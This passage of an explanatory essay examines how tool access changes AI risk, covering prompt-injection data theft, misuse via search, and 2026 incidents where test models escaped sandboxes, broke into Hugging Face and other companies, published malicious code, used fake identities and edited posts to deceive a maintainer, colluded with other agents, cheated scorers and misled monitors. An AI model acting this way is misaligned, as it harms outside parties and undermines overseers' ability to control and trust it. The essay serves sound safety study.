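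The woman might well do this without realising it. She connects her email so the chatbot can find the time of her interview, and leaves web access on so it can check the trains. Each tool seems reasonable, and either would be much safer without the other. An email account alone can supply all three ingredients if the model can send messages, since anyone can write to her.

Willison listed more than a dozen real products in which this happened between April 2023 and mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. In a later case that Willison describes, the security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden text in an online guide could make Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, collect passwords and code from a user's files and send them out through its browser.

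The companies usually fixed such flaws quickly by closing the way out. But that works only when one company controls the whole product. Users can now combine tools from different makers, and no maker can see the whole combination or remove part of it.

Willison's argument doesn't depend on how often injections succeed. This is its strength, but also the main point a developer might dispute. If injections almost never succeed against a well-defended browser, a user may reasonably accept the risk for a calendar of dentist's appointments, but perhaps not for a client's medical records, because one success would be enough to release them all. The rule also covers only data theft. A planted instruction can still make a chatbot with no private data give a false answer, which the user may act on.

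### When the user means harm

Search could also make a model more useful to someone who wants to do harm. The model can use it to update old knowledge, find a missing step in a procedure and collect facts about a person from many places. Someone's workplace, running route and holiday photographs may all be public, but they become more dangerous when a model can put them together for a stranger in a few minutes.

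OpenAI's 2021 analysis of live web access focused on what WebGPT itself might do and barely discussed malicious users. Developers now test for misuse much more thoroughly. In September 2026, Anthropic gave its models control of a computer and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and collecting data without permission. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75 per cent.

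These refusal rates measure how willing a model is to help, not how useful its help would be. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon applies to the model as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from search. The biology trials compared people using AI with people using only the internet, so they measured what a model adds to the web. To measure what search adds to a model, researchers would have to give one group a model with search and another group the same model without it.

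Web search probably adds more for some tasks than for others. A model may already be able to describe a well-documented laboratory method from its training text, in which case search would add little beyond a way to check the details. But that text can't include where a particular private person works this month, so nearly all the information useful for stalking or fraud would have to come from search.

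## What changes when the model can change things in the world?

A model with a search tool can find the woman a train, but she still has to buy the ticket. Suppose the developer adds a function that buys it for her. Like a search, this function returns a result, in this case a booking reference. It also takes £90 from her account and removes a seat from sale. These changes are called side effects. A search has them too, such as an entry in a website's log, but people use an action tool to get its side effects.

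How much a call changes depends on the arguments the model supplies as well as on the function. A model could use the same email function to send the woman a reminder about her interview or to send her employer her resignation.

### From an answer to an effect

When the scaffold runs every call automatically, the woman can't check the model's output before it takes effect. The money leaves her account before she knows which train the model chose, and she may first find out from the receipt. If the scaffold asks for her approval before each purchase, she can still stop a mistake, but only if she reads the request before approving it.

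Some effects are also permanent. The woman can easily move a calendar entry back, and she can change a flexible ticket for a fee. But she can't take back an email her employer has read, or recover a deleted file that had no backup. The 2012 advice to use an oracle's answers in reversible ways assumes that a person chooses how to use them, but when a model calls a tool itself, it has already made that choice.

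An agent's actions also change what it reads next. Write q for the user's request, a₁, a₂, … for the model's calls and o₁, o₂, … for their results. The model makes its next call, aₜ, with probability

p(aₜ | q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The same formula describes a model that searches, but searching doesn't change the timetable. A purchase changes the woman's inbox, her bank balance and the number of seats left, so the results of later calls depend on earlier ones. If the model books Wednesday by mistake, the railway emails her a confirmation. The next time the model checks her plans, it finds this genuine email and may move her dentist's appointment to fit the Wednesday trip.

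This feedback can also help, because a model that rereads the confirmation may spot the wrong day and cancel the ticket in time. When a call fails, the model can use the error message to choose another approach. This ability is much of what makes agents useful, but it also means an agent may keep trying when it would be better to stop.

### How small error rates add up

Small errors add up over an agent's many calls, as they do over the steps of a long plan. The numbers in this example are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that one tool call in 10,000 is harmful, that a task takes 200 calls, and that the errors are independent. The share of tasks with at least one harmful call is

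1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0198

or about 2 per cent. Now suppose that a text-only model gives a harmful answer equally often, once in 10,000, and that its reader catches nine in ten of these. Harm then follows 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 of the answers, or one in 100,000.

The agent's task is therefore nearly 2,000 times as likely to cause harm as the single answer. Making 200 calls multiplies the risk by about 200, and it rises by another factor of ten because no reader checks them. But the task also gets more done than one answer. Someone who did the same job by asking 200 questions would face a risk of about 0.2 per cent, so the agent is about ten times as risky for the same amount of work.

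Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. A model that misunderstands its task will tend to make many harmful calls in a row. If harmful calls came in runs of 20 at the same average rate, only about one task in 1,000 would contain any, but each of those tasks would contain 20. The rate may also rise during a long task, especially if the model gets stuck. OpenAI found both patterns when one of its tests went wrong in July 2026.

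### The tests of summer 2026

AI companies test how well their models can hack so that they know which safeguards to add before release. They usually run these tests in a sandbox with the normal safeguards switched off. In a common format called "capture the flag", the model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In July and August 2026, several companies disclosed that models in such tests had reached real computers.

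The first case became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to obtain a flag.

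The models had no permission to use the internet, but they got around the controls. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

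Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that the company's services use. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's models also used accounts on four other services, and agents later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

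Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

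People had chances to intervene. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, the company's responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not connect its models with the break-in until 20 July. Fortune (2026) listed this delay of about a week among the main findings of the company's report.

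OpenAI then shut the research model down, locked away its parameters and paused some training of newer models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's new rules. Automated monitors must now read the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or testing. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also rewarding models in training for recognising that a task is broken and stopping.

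OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which involved six runs and three models. Each model was playing capture the flag in an environment that an outside testing company, Irregular, had supplied. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

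In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

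Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began the search. It promised to monitor test records continuously, hold its own and its suppliers' test environments to higher security standards, and further train models not to go as far as Mythos 5 did. It also began talks with METR about an independent review.

Irregular's mistake affected other companies too. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website in Irregular's environment, again because a fictional target had the same name as a real one. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards. OpenAI's announcement also covers a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access.

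Within days, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service. A source told Mann that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the internal systems of the company it broke into (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). In a Reuters story carried by Shepparton News, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Rigsby's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* reported that Meta promised to publish a full account after finishing its investigation.

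Frontier Security, an outside American research firm, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using free sandbox software from the UK AI Security Institute, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Kimi K3 was supposed to solve a hacking problem on its own, but it went onto the internet and found the solution on GitHub, as Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* explains. It attacked nobody, so the only damage was to the test. But Kimi K3 is available to the public, whereas the other companies were testing unreleased models or had lowered their models' safeguards. Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

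### Faulty tests and misdirected goals

One reading is that the tests were mainly at fault. Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" ("harness" means roughly the same as "scaffold"). The models were told to break into a computer and that they couldn't reach the real internet, so they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

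Several of the disclosures also stem from one supplier's mistake, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of separate failures would be. Even at OpenAI, the models ran without the safeguards that customers get. When the company repeated the hacking tasks with the standard ChatGPT instructions and scaffold, it found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

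On the other reading, the models pursued their goal in ways their developers would have forbidden. The Hugging Face case is the best evidence, because the models had to defeat working controls to get out. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and carried on. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from copying private data.

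OpenAI treats the behaviour as misalignment and traces part of it to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and some earned rewards by doing so.

Accounts differ about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first said they were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most of the agents already had the right flag but had cheated to get it, and they expected the scorer to check how they got it. The scorer checked only the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores. On both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test, not to do damage for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

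Anthropic's cases fit the first reading less neatly than the company suggests. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. It also tried several ways of getting money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. The third model stopped, but only after it had broken in.

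The Kimi K3 case shows how both readings can be true. The sandbox's settings allowed some connections to GitHub, and the UK AI Security Institute replied that users of its software are responsible for such settings. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that his firm had found a leak in the sandbox, but added that "Kimi took advantage of that loophole" (eSecurity Planet, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*).

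In Bengio and colleagues' terms, a faulty sandbox gives a model more affordances, and the model's goal-directedness affects what it does with them. The fault in Irregular's environment explains why the models there could reach real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on. At OpenAI the agents found new affordances for themselves, so a better sandbox would help only until they found a gap in it too.

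### The same tests with text alone

A model limited to text could have produced few of these effects by itself. Given an ExploitGym task, it could have written attack code and guessed that Hugging Face might store something useful, but it couldn't have searched the internet for passwords or left messages for other agents. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to carry out the 17,600 actions by hand. At one a minute, that would take about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, and the person would have had plenty of time to notice whose servers were involved.

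Opus 4.7 could have recommended attacking a named company, but the testers knew the company was fictional and would have had no reason to attack a real one. Mythos 5 could have written the malicious package, since a program is text. To publish it, the model would have had to ask a person to open a registry account, and that request would probably have ended the exercise.

Without a connection to the outside, Anthropic's third model could have suggested how to scan for targets but couldn't have scanned any. Muse Spark 1.1 might have spotted a flaw in a service that somebody described to it, but it couldn't have altered the company's systems. Kimi K3 could have repeated the solution on GitHub only if its training text had included it, which would have spoiled the test just as badly.

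Many of the runs in Irregular's environment went wrong because the model falsely believed that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. This kind of mistake gives the reader a wrong answer when a model can only produce text, but here it led to break-ins at companies unrelated to the tests.

Restricting a model to text protects much less against a criminal, who can run the attack code and won't stop after noticing that the target is real. But the criminal still has to carry out the attack, and can't easily match hundreds of agents working day and night.

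### The European Commission's inquiries

These incidents have also raised the legal question of whether rules for AI products apply to a model that does harm while its maker is still testing it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

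In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies in public, but said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

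Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month, though the decision might slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it had not done so as of 6 December. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Both companies' models broke into other organisations during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources disagree and say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. One of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a commercial product, which may make it harder to treat the whole affair as research.

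An exemption for research is easier to defend when a test affects only the people who run it, as is nearly the case when a model returns text to its testers. OpenAI's test also affected Hugging Face, which had no part in it and whose staff had to detect and stop the intrusion themselves.

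## Does a model that answers safely also act safely?

A tool lets a model do more without changing its parameters, so one might expect a model that refuses to break a rule in conversation to also refuse when it has a payment function.

But the scaffold has to describe the function to the model, so the input changes even though the parameters don't. Without tools, the model produces a given text with probability p(text | request). With tools, the probability is

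p(text | request, descriptions of the tools)

and nothing guarantees that a refusal is as likely in the second case as in the first. Suppose the woman's employer won't pay more than £100 for a train ticket and forbids staff to split a journey to get round the limit. If she asks a chatbot about a £180 fare, it may tell her that the fare is too high. A model with a booking tool might buy her two £90 tickets.

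### A bank with a $1,000 limit

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested this with a simulated bank. Its rules forbade transfers of more than $1,000 and splitting a larger payment into parts. Two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same requests and rules in three set-ups. In the first, the model could only reply in text. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and the bank recorded prohibited transfers but let them go through. In the third, it had the same tool, but the bank blocked prohibited transfers.

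The researchers wrote five kinds of request, all worded as ordinary business requests, not as attacks. One kind was plain. The other four included a description of the transfer as an internal adjustment, some arithmetic, a claim to an administrator's authority, or an appeal to an emergency. The researchers ran 50 requests of each kind on two models in three set-ups, for a total of 1,500 runs.

The table shows how often each model broke the rules. In text, this means giving advice that violates them. With tools, it means making or attempting a prohibited transfer.

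| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, text only | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral 7B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | None reported | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | None reported | 76% |
| Arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the user asked for a $2,000 transfer and called it an internal correction. Without tools, the model replied that the amount was over the limit. When it had the tool and nothing was blocked, it made two transfers of $1,000, which the rules also forbade.

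Violation rates are hard to compare directly between models with and without a transfer tool. A model without the tool can't make a prohibited transfer, so its rate of violations by action is zero by design. If it says it can't transfer $2,000, that is also true whatever the limit is. A fairer test would be to have the text-only model write payment instructions for a clerk, then count how many break the rules.

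Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18 per cent of cases, although both models are described in the abstract as complying perfectly in text. Yu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to Mistral misreading the rules. In the emergency requests, Mistral's rate was the same with and without tools. Mistral 7B is a very small model and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. Still, it is hard to explain Llama's change from 0 to 63 per cent on plain requests by the scoring alone.

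Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted prohibited transfers in 82 per cent of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41 per cent. They conclude that a safeguard can hide a model's bad tendencies by blocking its attempts. Safeguards can do this, but these figures may not show it, because the 41 per cent comes from the set-up in which the bank blocked nothing. The paper counts 100 runs here, which is the total for both set-ups with tools. If Llama attempted prohibited transfers in 41 of the 50 runs in each set-up, and completed them only where the bank blocked nothing, there would be 82 attempts and 41 completions in 100 runs. Llama would then have completed the transfers in every run where it attempted them without a block.

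### Calling an action dangerous and then doing it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared answers and actions more closely by using the same situations for both. They made three tests from each of 328 records of AI agents doing something risky with simulated tools.

In the knowledge test, the model read a short description of a situation and had to say whether it was risky. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and an agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. In the identification test, the model judged the full record of the agent's commands and their results. In the execution test, the researchers cut the record off just before the risky step and had the model continue as the agent. Another model scored the safety of the continuation from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

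All nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98 per cent of the time. They passed the identification test between 60.3 and 88.4 per cent of the time, and the execution test between 4.8 and 25.6 per cent of the time. The gap between identification and execution was no smaller in more capable models.

The design exaggerates these gaps somewhat. Every case was risky, so a model that labelled everything risky would have got full marks on the first two tests. The execution test used only situations in which some agent had already gone wrong, and it required a perfect score.

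A further experiment avoids these problems by changing the instructions but not the situations. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test rose from 18.3 to 55.2 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's from 15.6 to 69.2. They also had a second copy of the same model criticise each action before it went ahead, using a short description like those in the knowledge test. This raised the pass rates to 79.6 and 78.1 per cent. The models could evidently recognise many of the dangers, but often didn't take them into account while working on a task.

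### Skill with tools

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that using tools well makes a model safer. The study ran about 8,700 simulated conversations in 132 scenarios, such as a patient asking a clinic's AI agent for a prescription. GPT-4o played the users, some of whom meant well while others were trying to cause harm. It also simulated the results of tool calls and judged the outcomes.

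In scenarios that required tools, models that used them more efficiently tended to cause less risk, with a correlation of −0.31. One agent that had to update a school's database could avoid a mistake by first looking up whether the user's information was correct. Another, based on Llama 3.1 70B, misused a heart-rate monitor and missed an athlete's abnormal reading.

The correlation of −0.31 between skill and risk is modest. Its square is about 0.1, so differences in skill account for about a tenth of the variation in risk. Skill may not reduce risk directly, since the larger models had probably also had more careful safety training. Skill also helps mainly against accidents. In the simulated bank, for example, Llama broke the rules by using the transfer tool competently.

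Other results from Zhou and colleagues fit the idea that models act less safely than they talk. The agents caused problems more often by misusing their tools than by writing something offensive or violent. When users had bad intentions, most models, though not Llama 3.1 405B, were at least as risky in scenarios with tools as in those without. Risks were lower for most models when users meant well, partly because these users sometimes supplied information the agent needed.

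### The UK institute's test

All these experiments used simulated tools, and developers have since replaced the models tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw newer models act against real people during a capture-the-flag challenge. It had run the challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the models took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

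In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

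Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led it to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond the intended task. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the model behaved the same way in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also says that AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

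### Replaying the attack

On the same day, AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether the model had attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. During the test, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas".

When the record of an agent's task grows too long, the scaffold has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced words like "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the model was on the real internet. From each version, they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked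 it a direct question about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet when it carried on with the task, it attacked just as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in every one of the 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing.)

They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in three of 25 runs, which is a poor result for such a plain instruction. But before they added it, the model had attacked in every run despite the facts about the maintainer, so it responded far more to a prohibition than to evidence that someone would be hurt.

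Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap, and only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on which question is asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether the attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5 and two other Claude models.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. It pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90 per cent of its replies, although many human programmers keep such files. It cited the 2026 date in 12 per cent, although that date was correct.

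The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", because all the bad reasons they found supported the conclusion that the attack was acceptable. The direction of the mistakes is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the maintainer was real and bad reasons are more likely to lead to a false conclusion than a true one. A fairer check would include cases where the target was simulated, to see whether the model also gave bad reasons for believing it was real. The comparison with other models is more convincing, since Mythos 5 gave more bad reasons than less capable Anthropic models.

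Bad reasons can also mislead the automated monitors that read a model's reasoning. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier test incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Questioning a model afterwards may not help much either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in another test, AISI caught all five models cheating on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

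### How widely current models differ

To test whether the attack was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them several times. Each model began with a summary of failed attempts and had the chance to attack somebody outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

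| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
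| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 usually held back because it judged an attack to be wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 usually saw no way to succeed. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well attack. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since most of its runs reached the length limit and ended early.

Models also differ widely in how they behave on everyday office tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Cheating in this test also includes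 tampering with the scoring program.

The share of runs in which a model cheated ranges from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Rates can also differ widely between models from the same company. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

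Gray Swan didn't run a text-only version, so we can't tell from these figures whether tools changed how the models behaved. But the models faced the same scenarios, and the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so access to tools alone isn't enough to make a model misbehave.

Even a very low average can hide a weakness in one scenario. The score is the mean of 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would also score 0.8 per cent. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on very hard ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Astra, tested before its release, took unauthorised actions more often than two previous OpenAI models. The two tests measure different things, and OpenAI has updated the model since,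 so the scores don't show whether the newer version would still do this.

### Why actions might differ from answers

Tang and colleagues suspect the cause is that safety training consists mostly of conversations. A model that has practised refusing thousands of dangerous questions has learned what to do when a person asks for something dangerous. During a long task, the danger instead comes up in the model's own next step, perhaps as one command among hundreds, and looks nothing like the training examples. Järviniemi and colleagues consider a similar explanation for Mythos 5, but they don't know enough about the model's training to test it.

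The effect of the safety guidelines fits this account, since a reminder would do little for a model that had never learned what was dangerous. The replays fit it too, because in 43 to 89 per cent of the runs where a model went on with the attack, depending on the model, its reasoning never mentioned harm to real people or systems. A question such as "Would this harm a real person?" makes the model consider the harm before it answers. Some of the difference between answers and actions may therefore come from the question itself, and would then shrink if the scaffold put this question in the prompt before every risky call.

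Pressure to finish the task could instead make a model less likely to consider the harm. Developers reward agents in training for completing tasks, and a model gets further on a hard task if it concludes that a forbidden route is allowed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured this kind of reasoning in Mythos 5. In the replays, the longer it worked on the task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* likewise attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

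Pressure explains the bank experiment less well. Llama broke the limit in 63 per cent of the plain requests, where nothing was urgent, but in only 12 per cent of the emergencies, so a model can break a rule with no pressure beyond the request itself. The emergency may have made the request look suspicious, or more like examples from the model's safety training.

Both explanations could be true, since training on conversations could leave a model with weak restraint and training on tasks could push it strongly to finish them. But they suggest different remedies. If the problem is too little practice, developers should add dangerous situations to the training of agents. If the problem is the reward for finishing, they also need to stop rewarding success achieved by forbidden means, or that reward will work against the extra practice.

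Whether a model acts safely is harder to measure when it suspects it is being tested. It may attack because it believes its surroundings are simulated and nobody will be hurt, which makes the test overstate the danger, or it may behave unusually well because it thinks someone is testing its ethics, which makes the test understate it. In 89 per cent of AISI's simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were made up, so its 32 per cent figure is difficult to interpret.

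The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their ethics were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have better values or may be better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute it to better training. Safe answers in conversation are just as hard to interpret, and perhaps harder, because a direct question about whether an attack would be harmful looks very much like a test.

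Models can believe that nothing is real even outside simulations, where acting on that belief can do harm. Mythos 5, for example, called a real maintainer simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76 per cent of the traffic from its staff's everyday use of a model, and they therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its situation as a simulation.

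## Why do developers turn question-answering systems into agents?

A system that answers questions well needs very little extra software to become an agent. The short, simplified program below queries an oracle for advice, carries it out, sends back the result and queries the oracle again.

```
1  goal = "Get me to Edinburgh by two on Tuesday for under £100"
2  notes = ""
3  repeat:
4      answer = oracle(goal + notes + "What should be done next?")
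5      if answer is "nothing": stop
6      result = carry_out(answer)
7      notes = notes + answer + result
```

On line 4, the oracle still receives a question and returns text, as it would for a person. Its first answer might be "Look up Tuesday's trains" and its second, with the timetable now in the notes, "Buy a ticket for the eight o'clock". Line 6 could show each answer to the woman and wait for her to type in what happened, which lets her ignore bad advice. If it instead passes the answer to software that can search and pay, the oracle and the loop together are an agent. Commercial agents are more elaborate versions of this loop, with tool calls in place of plain answers.

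The oracle's developer controls line 4 but its users control line 6, so the safety of even an honest oracle that never acts depends on users keeping a person on line 6. The developer could try to make the oracle refuse questions from programs, but "What should be done next?" looks the same whether it comes from a program or a traveller. Each user's access limits the damage, so the woman's loop can spend her money but can't close the railway.

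### Why the loop failed in 2023

In the spring of 2023, programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran GPT-4 in loops like this one. They became famous within weeks, but they often repeated steps or strayed from the task, and few people got much useful work out of them.

One reason is that errors add up over a loop's many steps, as they do in any long plan. If every step has to go right, and each does so independently with probability s, the chance of completing n steps falls to one half when

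n = ln 0.5 / ln s ≈ 0.69 / (1 − s)

A model that gets 95 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 14 steps without an error. At 99 per cent, the number rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent to about 693. Someone who asks one question at a time may hardly notice the improvement from 95 to 99.9 per cent, but it makes the loop useful for tasks about 50 times as long. A model that can detect a failed step and retry it can complete even longer tasks.

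Memory has also improved. According to Stein, customer service agents built on GPT-4 typically handled simple requests and kept no record of earlier ones, while research agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 use several layers of memory to make steady progress on long projects. Developers have also trained newer models on whole tasks with tools, so their training included working in a loop.

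*Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) discusses the view that intelligence is the hard part of building an agent and agency is the easy part. The failures of 2023 fit this view, because the loop was easy to write but the model inside it wasn't good enough. The view also agrees with Barak's account, in which most of an agent's intelligence is in the predictor. But prompting alone didn't produce enough agency, so developers also had to train models for it.

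### Karnofsky's case for tools

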